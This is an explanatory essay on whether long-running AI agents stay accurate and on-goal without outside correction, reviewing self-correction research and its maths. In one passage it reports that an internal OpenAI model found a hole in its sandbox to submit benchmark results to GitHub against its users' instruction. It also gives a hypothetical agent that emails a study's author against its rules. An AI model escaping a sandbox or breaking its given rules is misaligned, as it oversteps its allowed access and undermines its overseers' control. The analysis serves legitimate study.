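# Can long-running AI agents stay calibrated and aligned without external correction?

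## What it means for an agent to run without external correction

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model receives the result, until the model declares the job done or someone stops it. Examples include coding assistants and agents that order stock, survey research or write mathematical proofs. A person has plenty of chances to notice a mistake in a short run, but in a run of several days the agent may take thousands of actions between human checks, and much of what it reads is text it wrote itself. The question is whether such an agent can keep its beliefs accurate, its confidence calibrated and its goal intact when nothing outside it shows where it has gone wrong.

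### The loop, and three ways back into it

Suppose a charity gives an agent a week to find out whether free school breakfasts improve attendance. It tells the agent to use only published studies and to contact nobody. The model behind the agent receives text containing the goal, the rules and a list of tools, such as web search, a file editor and a way to run code. It replies with a search request. The surrounding software, called the harness, runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model reads the longer text and replies with its next request, perhaps to open a paper. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) notes that most agents share this basic loop, whatever their job. By Friday the charity's agent has read two hundred papers, filled a spreadsheet, written a script to pool the results and drafted a report.

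On Monday, the agent takes notes on a study that found attendance rose from 80 to 84 percent of pupils. The abstract correctly calls this a 5 percent increase, but the agent writes "up 5 percentage points" when the correct figure is 4.

That slip can come back as input through the context, stored memory or the model's weights. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, groups agent memory by the same three places.

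The *context* is the text the model can see when it produces its next output. On Tuesday the note is still in the context. The format may show that the agent wrote it, but nothing marks it as wrong. When the context fills up, the harness usually replaces the older parts with a short summary (compaction), and the model writes that summary too.

*Stored memory* means files, notes and databases that sit outside the context until the agent fetches them. By Thursday the paper is no longer in the context, and all that remains is a spreadsheet cell containing a 5, which the pooling script reads.

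The *weights* are the numbers inside the model that training sets. They don't change during an ordinary week-long run. But a developer may later train the model, or its successor, on transcripts of such runs, and a habit of misreading percentages could then spread to every future project. This is the slowest of the three routes and probably the hardest to undo.

How much each route matters depends on what "long-running" means. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani distinguishes a process that runs for hours or days, perhaps calling the model thousands of times, from an agent whose identity persists across tasks. The second kind relies far more on stored memory, because each new task may start with an empty context.

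### Calibrated, aligned, and four ways to fail

An agent is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the claims it makes with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent should be true. Over a long task, this applies to the claims it makes along the way ("this study is sound") as well as the one at the end ("the review is finished"). An agent can be calibrated without being very accurate. If it is right 60 percent of the time and states 60 percent confidence, it is calibrated, and the charity can plan around it.

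*Aligned* often means having good values in general. For an agent on a task, a narrower sense is enough, in which its behaviour stays faithful to the goal and rules that people gave it, including the ones any sensible reader would take as implied. Chen and colleagues use a related term, *coherence*, for actions that stay consistent with a single evolving understanding of the goal and the plan. An agent can be coherent without being aligned if it misreads its goal and then consistently pursues the misreading.

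People often run together four failures that need different remedies:

- A **wrong belief** is the 5 in the spreadsheet. ("Belief" is shorthand for whatever the agent asserts or acts on.)
- **Misplaced confidence** concerns the certainty attached to a claim. An agent can hold a false figure with proper doubt, or a true one with far too little.
- A **forgotten instruction**: on Thursday the agent emails a study's author to ask for missing data, because the summary of Monday's context left out the rule against contacting anyone.
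- A **changed value**: the rule is still in view and the agent sends the email anyway, because over the week a complete dataset has come to count for more in its choices than the charity's wishes.

The last two look identical to the charity because an email went out in both cases. Repeating the rule would help if the agent had forgotten it, but not if the agent's priorities had changed.

Willison (2026) highlights a clear example of forgetting from a postmortem by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In March 2026, Anthropic changed the harness of Claude Code, its coding agent, to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug in the harness, rather than the model, repeated the clearing on every later turn. Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive, and users complained that the model had become worse.

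Other cases are harder to classify. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model working on a public benchmark. Its users had told it to post results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions told entrants to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, which was meant to keep it off the open internet, and submitted to GitHub. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training on this kept the model aligned for longer, so forgetting probably explains part of the behavior. But forgetting doesn't easily explain why the model spent an hour getting past a barrier. It's also unclear whether the model changed during the run. It may have been disposed to get around obstacles from the start, in which case it didn't drift.

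### What counts as external correction

External correction is information from outside the model and its own outputs that bears on whether the agent is right or on-goal. It can be a test result, a true label, fresh data or a human's reply. The agent receives outside information at almost every step of its loop, but that information counts as correction only if it bears on the possible error. For example, a "File saved" message comes from outside the model but doesn't indicate whether the cell should hold a 5 or a 4.

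An agent runs without external correction if it receives none *during the run*, even though its weights still reflect the correction it received in training. A model starts its week having already been corrected a great deal by human ratings and tasks with checkable answers. That training may have made it a careful reader of tables, but it can't have taught it that this particular cell is wrong.

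How far that inheritance extends may depend on the kind of work. Training by trial and reward has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

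Three ordinary events show where the edges of the definition lie.

A unit test is a small program that checks whether a piece of code gives the expected output. A failed test is external correction because the computer runs the code and the model doesn't control the outcome. But if the agent wrote the test, the expected output is the model's own, and a failure shows only that its code and its test disagree. If the code returns 5 percentage points, a test that expects 5 percentage points will pass even if that figure is wrong.

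A second look by the same model doesn't count as external correction, even when a fresh copy does the looking, because no information has come in from outside. It can still be useful. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the log of that run, records a false lemma that one agent reviewed and passed. Another agent then found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about. If that agent ran a program, the program's output was external information. If it worked through the case in its own text, the second look caught the error by using a different method, without any new information.

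A search result is an external signal if other people wrote the text and it bears on the point. If the agent looks up the breakfast study again and finds "from 80 to 84 percent", that is a correction. But the agent chooses the query, and may choose one that can only return text that agrees with it. The page may also be wrong, or another model may have written it, so external signals vary a lot in how useful they are.

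### How long agents run now

Agents usually work for short stretches at a time. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds before the agent stopped or the user interrupted it. The 99.9th-percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

By the summer of 2026, the longest runs lasted days. In July, OpenAI described models whose actions may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks". The Fermat run involved dozens of agents and lasted from 7 to 17 August. Humans occasionally commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

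The "time horizon" in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is how long a human expert needs for tasks at which a model succeeds half the time. It measures task difficulty, and METR warns against reading it as the time an agent can work alone.

Agents that run unattended may still receive plenty of correction. Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, describes a computer that wakes five times a day and starts Claude Code on eight software projects, unattended. But the agent only proposes changes. Holloran reviews and merges them, and the next session starts from the result. Prakash's example, an agent that restocks a factory, can take weeks over one order, mostly waiting for a manager or supplier to answer. Anthropic sampled nearly one million agent actions from its public interface, and 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop somewhere.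 In the Fermat run, corrections came from Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Long runs with no external correction seem to be rare in practice, so most of the evidence about them must come from experiments.

### The argument that such an agent must get worse

The case against the uncorrected agent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Later steps depend on the agent's own earlier output.
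2. Some of that output is wrong or off-goal, and the agent cannot reliably tell which.
3. Uncorrected errors make further errors likelier.
4. So accuracy and fidelity to the goal fall as the run lengthens.

Practitioners often give a cruder version. Shyamal Anadkat, a former applied AI engineer at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that a system with 95 percent accuracy on single steps becomes chaotic over a 20-step workflow. Only about one run in three would finish without a slip (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), assuming that slips are independent and that no later step repairs one. The estimate is too optimistic about slips being independent if premise 3 is true, and too pessimistic about repair if agents can catch their own mistakes. A run with a slip can also still succeed.

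Premise 1 is the hardest to refute because it is close to what makes a task long. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them at the same time. An agent could still rely less on its earlier work by going back to its sources, such as by reopening the paper on Thursday instead of trusting the cell.

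The disputed half of premise 2 is whether agents can recognize their own mistakes. The premise would be false if a model reviewed its own work with no new information and reliably fixed more errors than it introduced. Chen and colleagues read the literature as showing that this kind of review, called intrinsic self-correction, does not reliably improve reasoning. The Fermat log has examples of agents both catching and missing their own mistakes. On the last day, one agent cancelled a term on the wrong side of an equation, noticed, and redid the step. Less than three hours later, an agent discovered that it had missed the same kind of mistake in a review, but it had looked again only because another agent objected. Because premise 2 is a claim about rates, it can't be tested with excerpts like these, most of which Claude chose itself.

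Experimenters can test premise 3 fairly directly by planting errors in an agent's context and counting the errors it makes afterward. If the agent errs no more often after its own mistakes than after a clean history, the premise is false.

The conclusion would be wrong if agents kept up their quality over long runs with no outside signal. The Fermat proof doesn't show this, because Lean rejected every invalid proof along the way. Lean doesn't check whether an agent is choosing the right thing to prove next, though, and its corrections weren't enough at first. Anthropic reports that in the early attempts, the agents quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the team moved them to a platform that kept a graph of every theorem statement and its links to the others.

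"Fall as the run lengthens" could also describe either a decline that levels off or one that continues. Suppose the charity's agent spoils one in twenty of its sound notes each day and repairs one in five of its bad ones. The share of bad notes rises, then levels off at one in five, where repairs keep pace with the damage. Without repairs, every note eventually goes bad. The charity might be able to accept one bad note in five, depending on which notes its conclusion rests on. Over the first two or three days, an agent that makes repairs would look much the same as one that doesn't.

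## Whether a model can find and fix mistakes in its own answer

Premise 2 depends on what happens when a model reviews its own work. In 2022 and 2023, many researchers hoped models could correct their own mistakes, because recognizing a mistake often seems easier than avoiding one. They prompted a model to answer a question, criticize its answer and answer again, and reported large gains. One such method, RCI, raised scores on a test of everyday knowledge by about 15 percentage points.

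### Taking away the answer key

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that RCI and another popular method, Reflexion, had used the true answers to decide when to stop. The model kept trying until its answer matched the true one. Right answers were therefore never revised, so the score could rise but not fall.

Two rounds of this can raise a score substantially even if the model only guesses at random. CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, has five options per question, and GPT-3.5 got 75.8 percent right at the first attempt. If it had crossed off each rejected option and picked randomly from the rest, two more guesses would have found the answer to half of the questions it missed, bringing the score to 87.9 percent. Its actual score after two rounds was 89.7 percent.

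Huang and colleagues then ran the loop without the answer key, so the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. It answered, wrote a review of its answer and answered again using the review, for up to two rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on CommonSenseQA and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

| Model and test | First answer | After review, with the key | After two reviews, no key |
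|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 62.0 | not tested | 36.5 |
| Llama-2, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | not tested | 36.5 |

These results are for 2023 models and vary widely among them. Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 scored much lower after reviewing their own answers, while GPT-4-Turbo, the newest of the four models, hardly changed. With the gentlest of three review prompts, its score fell by half a percentage point on each test. Huang and colleagues gave it only 200 questions per test, so that drop is a single question, and the result for this model is closer to no gain than to harm.

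Asking a model to review its answer can make the answer worse. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer, but when it changed one, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options tend to look relevant, and Huang and colleagues suspect that asking the model to review its answer makes it more likely to pick another one.

Two rates decide the outcome. The *retention rate* is the chance that a right answer is still right after the model reviews it, and the *repair rate* is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. If a is the accuracy before the review, then

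accuracy after one review = a × retention rate + (1 − a) × repair rate.

If a model gets 90 percent of its answers right, reviewing them can lower its accuracy even if it corrects many of its mistakes, because it has nine times as many right answers as wrong ones. Correcting half of its mistakes would add 5 percentage points, but changing 6 percent of its right answers to wrong ones would subtract 5.4, for a net loss of 0.4 points. A test that uses an answer key to stop the review once an answer is correct prevents the model from spoiling any right answers, so it doesn't measure whether the model can recognize which answers to keep, which is the harder half of the problem.

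A measured gain from self-review can be misleading if the comparison is unfair. Self-Refine, another method from 2023, raised scores on a constrained writing task from 44 to 67, but its review prompt described the task more fully than its first prompt had. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model's first answers scored 81.8, and reviewing them lowered the score to 75.1. They also tested debate, in which three copies of a model criticize one another's answers. On GSM8K, debate using nine responses scored 83.0 percent, while asking the model nine separate times and taking the most common answer scored 88.2 percent.

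In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues turned such complaints into conditions for a fair test. The experiment must use only information available in real use, which rules out an answer key, and must start from the best first answer the model can give. If the claim is that self-correction beats other methods, the experiment must compare it with a strong alternative such as majority voting. Under those conditions, their survey found no earlier work in which a model's prompted feedback on itself reliably helped with general tasks. It found that self-correction did work when the feedback came from a reliable outside source, when developers had fine-tuned the model on a large amount of correction data, and in some unusually suitable tasks, such as those whose answers break into parts that the model can check separately. They concluded that the bottleneck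 was producing the feedback.

### Noticing, locating and repairing

"Feedback" still covers several skills. A model has to suspect that something is wrong, find the step where it went wrong, and redo that step better. A weakness in any of these skills could produce the falls that Huang and colleagues saw.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding mistakes separately from fixing them in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 worked solutions that PaLM 2, a Google model, had written to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects that people swap. Human annotators, or a program for one of the puzzles, marked the first wrong step in each solution. The researchers then asked five models to give the number of the first wrong step, or "no" if every step was correct. GPT-4 did best, answering correctly 52.9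 percent of the time. The mistakes weren't subtle, since annotators with no special training agreed about them almost perfectly.

Asking a model to check each step of a solution gives it more chances to report a mistake that isn't there. When Tyen and colleagues asked for a judgement on every step instead of one on the whole solution, the models reported mistakes in more of the solutions that had none.

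Results looked better for fixing mistakes whose location was already marked. The researchers cut off PaLM 2's solution just before the marked step, then had the model write a different step and continue to a new answer. This fixed between 18 and 44 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Restarting from a random step fixed only 5 to 22 percent, so knowing where the mistake was helped. The method also made up to 11 percent of the right answers wrong, though some of those had relied on a faulty step.

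Whether the method raises overall accuracy depends on how accurate the model already is. On the swapped-objects puzzle, even with the mistakes correctly marked, it repaired 43.9 percent of wrong answers but spoiled 6.7 percent of right ones. Tyen and colleagues calculated that at those rates a model starting at 50 percent accuracy would rise to 68.6 percent, while one starting at 99 percent would fall to 92.8 percent. The break-even point is about 87 percent.

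Models have since become much better at finding the first mistake in a solution. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports results for newer models on the same test. OpenAI's o3 found the first mistake in 64 to 92 percent of cases, depending on the puzzle, compared with 17 to 62 percent for GPT-4. The general claim that models cannot find reasoning errors is therefore out of date. But o3 was checking solutions written by PaLM 2, not its own. A model's own mistakes may be harder for it to find, because whatever led it to make them could also lead it to approve them.

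Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested three older models on their own wrong answers to some harder GSM8K problems. Claude 3 Haiku recognized only 10 percent of its wrong answers as wrong, yet it corrected 29 percent when asked to check them and fix any errors. GPT-3.5 recognized 82 percent and corrected 27 percent. A model apparently doesn't need to notice a mistake to correct it. It can solve the problem again and happen to get a better answer, though the same process could just as easily replace a right answer with a wrong one. Li's experiment couldn't test for this because it included only wrong answers. GPT-3.5's 82 percent is hard to interpret for the same reason, since a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100 percent.

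Li also gave each model a hint about where its error was, based on the model's own guess. The hints cut the repair rate roughly in half for GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, probably because the guesses were poor, since Tyen and colleagues found that hints with the true location helped. Li writes that the hints hurt all three models, but the third, DeepSeek-Chat, repaired 8 of its 30 mistakes with hints and only 5 without. Li's main claim, that the strongest model repairs the smallest share of its errors, relies on the same 30 mistakes, which are too few to support it.

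### With and without an oracle

A model can locate its mistakes more easily if it writes its reasoning in separate steps from the start. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a procedure called Thought-ICS that uses this structure. The model writes one complete step at a time until it reaches an answer, which a verifier then checks. If the verifier marks the answer wrong, the model names the first faulty step, the software deletes everything from that step onward, and the model continues from the remaining steps. The loop repeats until an answer passes or the attempts run out.

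Asked to name the faulty step, the eight models in the study backed up far enough to remove the first error about 65 percent of the time. With ordinary unbroken reasoning the figure was about 42 percent. (Three stronger models decided where the first error really was, and they agreed with one another unanimously only half the time, so both figures are rough.)

The design allows a direct comparison of two judges. One is an oracle, which knows the true answer and tells the model only that it is wrong, not where. The other is the model itself. Here are the scores of the four largest models on 100 problems from AIME, an American maths competition for strong school students:

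| Model | Ordinary reasoning | Step by step, no review | Model judges itself | Model judges itself, with fallback | Oracle judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21 | 61 | 30 | 63 | 72 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 18 | 53 | 47 | 47 | 62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39 | 41 | 38 | 42 | 54 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24 | 65 | 46 | 67 | 70 |

Samanta and colleagues report that the oracle version beats ordinary reasoning by 20 to 40 points. In three of these rows, most of the improvement comes from writing step by step, before any review. Part of that gain may be an artefact, because ordinary reasoning had to fit into 2,048 tokens, which is tight for a competition problem. Measured from the second column, which is a fairer baseline, the oracle adds 5 to 13 points, while using the model's own verdict lowers the score by 3 to 31.

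Across all the models and tests, a model judging its own answers flagged 68 percent of the wrong ones as wrong, but also a third of the right ones. The loop then revised those right answers and often made them wrong. Overall, it spoiled 10.9 percent of the answers that had been right and fixed 6.2 percent of those that had been wrong. When Samanta and colleagues collected nine verdicts on each answer and revised it only if all nine were "wrong", the loop spoiled 6.0 percent of the right answers and fixed 3.5 percent of the wrong ones.

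The fallback version did help, by returning to the first answer when the model judged its answer wrong but couldn't find a faulty step, or when it used up its attempts without reaching an answer it judged correct. Of the right answers that were revised, 51 percent had become wrong in the first situation and 77 percent in the second. In the table, the fallback turns most of the losses into gains of a point or two, which is a small improvement for a lot of extra computing.

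The oracle's figures also need some caution, for the same reason as RCI's. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, went from 20 to 63 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Someone guessing blindly would score 25 percent on the first attempt and could do very well if told "wrong" after each miss. Samanta and colleagues say it remains unclear whether their method corrects errors or just resamples cleverly.

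### Whether it matters who made the mistake

A model might also miss an error that it is able to fix. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested for this by presenting the same error either as the model's own or as someone else's.

Chat models receive text in which hidden markers separate the user's turns from the model's. In one condition, Tsui put both a question, such as "What is 1 + 1?", and a wrong answer, "The answer is 3," in the user's turn and let the model reply. In the other, Tsui left only the question in the user's turn and put the wrong answer in the model's own turn, as though the model had just written it, and the model could continue from there. If a model corrects the error in the first condition but not in the second, it evidently knows enough to correct it, so the failure must have a cause other than lack of knowledge.

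Tsui measured the gap like this:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

A blind spot score of 0 means that a model recovers from an error equally often whether the error is in the user's turn or its own, and 1 means that it never recovers from an error in its own turn. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, scored 0.57 on trivial questions, because it reached the right answer 99.7 percent of the time when the error was the user's and 42.7 percent when it was its own. The average score was 0.645 across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning, tested on three sets of questions that ranged up to hard maths.

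Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. On the trivial questions, accuracy rose from 50 to 96 percent when the error was in the model's own turn. "Wait" contains no information about the answer, so the models must already have been able to correct the error. Tsui attributes the blind spot to fine-tuning data with many polished answers and almost no corrections.

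This is good evidence that a model can have the ability to correct its mistakes and not use it. It's weaker evidence that adding "Wait" would help in practice, because every item in the benchmark contained an error. Nobody measured how the word affects right answers, and the results without an answer key suggest that prompting a model to doubt itself can lower its accuracy. The design also can't separate the effect of whose error it was from the effect of where the error appeared. An error in the model's turn comes at the end of a finished answer, where the model would normally stop, while an error in the user's turn calls for a reply.

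That second point may explain a result that seems to conflict with Tsui's. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that a range of open-weight models, including models without fine-tuning for long reasoning, robustly corrected errors planted in their chains of reasoning. A model partway through a calculation may run into a contradiction as it continues.

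Planted errors are also a limited test because the model didn't make them. Hardly any model would write that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui therefore also collected errors that three small models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, had made and left uncorrected, and showed these to the same models in the user's turn. They caught between 4.3 and 10.8 percent. Tsui calls this a lower bound on the share of errors that a model knew enough to catch, which is fair, since a model could miss an error in the user's turn for reasons other than ignorance. Still, presenting the errors as the user's led the models to catch at most about one in nine. The 64.5 percent figure applies to errors chosen to be ones the model could catch, while most of the mistakes these small models actually made seem to have been beyond their ability to catch.

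An agent's designers can partly choose where text appears in its context. When the charity's agent reopens its spreadsheet, the 5 comes back as tool output rather than as part of the agent's own turn. Tsui suggests that multi-agent systems could exploit this by passing one agent's output to another as outside input. If labelling text as the model's own is what suppresses correction, an agent might read its note more critically when it comes back from a file than when it is still in the agent's own turn. None of these experiments tested that, and the small gain on natural errors is a reason not to expect much.

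### Which tasks benefit

More recent models sometimes improve their answers a great deal by reviewing them. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on six benchmarks with no outside feedback. One benchmark was split in two, which made seven test sets and 35 comparisons of first answers with revised ones. Nineteen showed a statistically significant improvement and four showed a decline.

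The biggest gains came on Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem has variables that can be true or false and a set of clauses, each of which holds if at least one of its parts is true. The task is to choose values that make every clause hold. Such values can be extremely hard to find, but checking them is straightforward. With review, accuracy rose from 35 to 65 percent for Mistral Large, from 79 to 93 percent for DeepSeek V3.1, and from 97 to 100 percent for a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. On average, review removed about two thirds of the errors.

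Reviewing its own answers affected Claude Haiku 4.5 very differently on two tasks. It first solved 177 of 234 SAT problems, and after the review it kept all 177 correct answers and fixed 42 of the 57 wrong ones. On 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, its score rose from 22 to 27, which wasn't a significant change. But it kept only 5 of its 22 correct answers (23 percent) and corrected 22 of the 178 wrong ones, which looks much more like answering the questions afresh than checking its first answers.

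SAT is different because the question contains the clauses that a correct answer must satisfy. The model can check its answer against them one by one, without new information and without relying on a general sense of whether the answer seems right. An expert-knowledge question includes nothing similar to check against, so a model that misremembers a fact will probably check its answer against the same bad memory.

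To see whether this holds more widely, Stav and colleagues tested models on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks. They had two other models rate how easily an answer to each task could be checked, and compared the ratings with the average gain from review. The rank correlation was 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match in order. The amount of reasoning a task needed also correlated with the gain, at 0.54. Review lowered scores by 4.3 points on movie recommendation, which rated low on both measures. It raised them by 16.2 points on zebra puzzles, in which a list of clues determines who lives where, although these rated below the middle for ease of checking. For Gemini 3 Pro alone, the correlation with ease of checking was only 0.13, perhaps because that model had few errors left to fix.

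This study has two gaps by the standards of Kamoi and colleagues. It didn't compare review with asking the model several times and voting, so it can't show that review was the best use of the extra computing. The first prompts and the review prompts also gave the model different instructions. The first SAT prompt only asked for values that satisfy all the clauses, while the review prompt explained how to verify each clause in turn. Stav and colleagues made sure the review prompts added no facts about the task, but a procedure can also help. The model might have needed the review less if it had received those instructions at the start, as happened with Self-Refine.

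Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in the opposite way on Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to help another pick out target words. It replaced its clue in 98.7 percent of reviews, and its score fell. When no answer is clearly right, a request to reconsider can act as an instruction to change something.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports more favorable results from a second broad test, CorrectBench. Self-correction improved accuracy, especially on complex reasoning. The test averages the scores of several models on seven sets of about 100 questions each. On GPQA, Self-Refine raised the score from 18.6 to 40.7 percent. But the starting score was below the 25 percent expected from blind guessing, so the models could have done better on their first answers, and a second prompt may have fixed a problem that a better first prompt would have avoided.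 On GSM8K, where the starting score was reasonable, Self-Refine scored 91.7 percent, while a plain instruction to reason step by step scored 92.0 percent without any review.

In CorrectBench, Tie and colleagues tested Reflexion with and without external tools. It raised accuracy on all six tests, by 2 to 8 points, when it had the tools, but lowered accuracy on five of the six, by 10 to 19 points, when it didn't. Reflexion's designers meant it to work with outside feedback, so the version without tools isn't a fair sample of everything a model can do alone. But the result does show that accuracy can fall when developers keep a correction loop and remove the source of the corrections.

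### What "cannot self-correct" still means

On SAT problems, several models now fix far more errors than they introduce, so premise 2 doesn't hold for all work. It still holds for answers that the model can't check independently, for two reasons. Some errors come from a lack of knowledge, and reviewing the answer doesn't fix those. The model also raises false alarms, where it mistakes a correct answer for a wrong one. False alarms matter more as models improve, because a model that is nearly always right has far more correct answers to ruin than wrong ones to fix. Unless it also gets better at judging its own answers, it does better to leave them unchanged.

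None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, and some of the numbers will have changed. Later models get far more training in checking their own work, which changes how often they find and fix mistakes but not what information they have to check an answer against.

Whether the agent can find its mistake depends on when it looks. On Monday, the charity's agent has the study open, with "from 80 to 84 percent" a few lines above its own note. Subtracting one number from the other exposes the mistake, and a current model asked to check the note would very likely catch it. By Thursday, the agent has only the spreadsheet cell, which contains a 5. That number is as plausible as the others in the column, so however carefully the agent reviews the sheet, it has no reason to prefer a 4 unless it reopens the paper. Nearly all the experiments above tested models with the whole problem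 still in view, as on Monday.

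## What repeated self-review converges to

An agent that runs for a week can review the same work many times. If the first review moves a score by a few points, the next nine might move it much further or hardly at all. We can predict which from the retention and repair rates alone, provided those rates stay the same from one review to the next.

### Where the score settles

Yang, Zhang and colleagues defined the two rates in *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) and measured them for 11 models. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), they worked out what happens when a model keeps reviewing its answer. In each round, the model sees the question and its latest answer, and answers again.

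By the law of total probability, each round changes accuracy in the same way as a single review:

new accuracy = accuracy × retention rate + (1 − accuracy) × repair rate

The score stops moving when a review spoils as many answers as it repairs, which happens when accuracy × (1 − retention rate) equals (1 − accuracy) × repair rate. Solving for accuracy gives

limit = repair rate ÷ (1 − retention rate + repair rate)

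Subtracting the limit from both sides of the first equation shows that each review multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by the retention rate minus the repair rate. After t reviews,

accuracy = limit − (retention rate − repair rate)ᵗ × (limit − starting accuracy)

The starting accuracy appears only in the last term, which shrinks towards zero. The more answers are right, the more the model can spoil and the fewer it can fix, so accuracy moves towards the same level from any starting point. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving Llama 3 8B sets of answers that were 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent right. After repeated review, accuracy ended at the same level for every set.

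The table applies the formula to some of the 2024 rates for GSM8K, in percent. The last column is calculated from those rates. The 2024 experiments stopped after one review.

| Model | First answer | After one review | Retention rate | Repair rate | Calculated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 61.2 | 60.9 | 95.9 | 5.6 | 58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 78.1 | 91.7 | 44.9 | 84 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3 | 84.0 | 95.6 | 33.8 | 88 |
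| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 | 92.1 | 96.8 | 23.9 | 88 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.7 | 95.9 | 99.9 | 7.5 | 99 |

GPT-4 Turbo starts 12 points ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but at these rates both would end up at 88 percent. Qwen corrects few of its mistakes but still has the highest limit, because it rarely changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

A score can change little after one review and still be far from its limit. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, DeepSeek 7B's accuracy fell from 57.8 to 57.6 percent after one review. The model kept 98.8 percent of its right answers and corrected 1.2 percent of its wrong ones, which gives a limit of about 50 percent, the same as tossing a coin. At these rates, the score would take nearly 30 reviews to fall halfway to that limit.

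The limit also depends on the wording of the request. The rates in the table come from asking the same question again. When Yang and colleagues used a prompt that pushed Llama 3 8B to criticize its answers, its repair rate on GSM8K rose from 44.9 to 47.9 percent, but its retention rate fell from 91.7 to 77.7 percent. That lowers the calculated limit from 84 to 68 percent, below the model's starting score. In the 2025 experiments, the prompt "Are you sure?" made the same model's accuracy fall round after round towards a lower limit.

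Before-and-after scores alone aren't enough to calculate the limit. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) reanalyzes a result from Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. The model may have fixed none of its nine mistakes and made eight right answers wrong, or fixed all nine and made 17 right answers wrong. The formula gives a limit of 0 percent in the first case and 92 percent in the second.

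### Two examples from one model

Stav and colleagues published the Claude Haiku 4.5 counts needed for the formula. They ran only one review, so the scores below for later reviews are calculated from these counts, not measured.

On the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the model's first answers were right on 35 percent of questions, or 140 of every 400. When the model reviewed its answers, it kept 87 of those 140 (a retention rate of 0.62) and repaired 51 of the 260 wrong ones (a repair rate of 0.20). At these rates, accuracy goes from 35.0 to 34.5 to 34.3 percent and settles at about 34.1. It changes little because the model happened to start close to this limit. If 90 percent of its first answers had been right, the same rates would have lowered its accuracy to 58 percent after one review, 44 after two and 38 after three.

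Once the score reaches 34.1 percent, each further review would change about 52 right answers to wrong and about 52 wrong answers to right. The score would stay the same even though about a quarter of the 400 answers would change each time.

On the SAT problems, the same model's retention rate was 1 (177 out of 177) and its repair rate was 0.74 (42 out of 57). At these rates, accuracy rises from 75.6 percent to 93.6 percent after one review and about 98 percent after two, with a limit of 100 percent. That limit is uncertain, because a model that spoils up to 1.7 percent of its right answers could still keep all 177 by luck, and a loss rate of 1.7 percent would lower the limit to about 98 percent.

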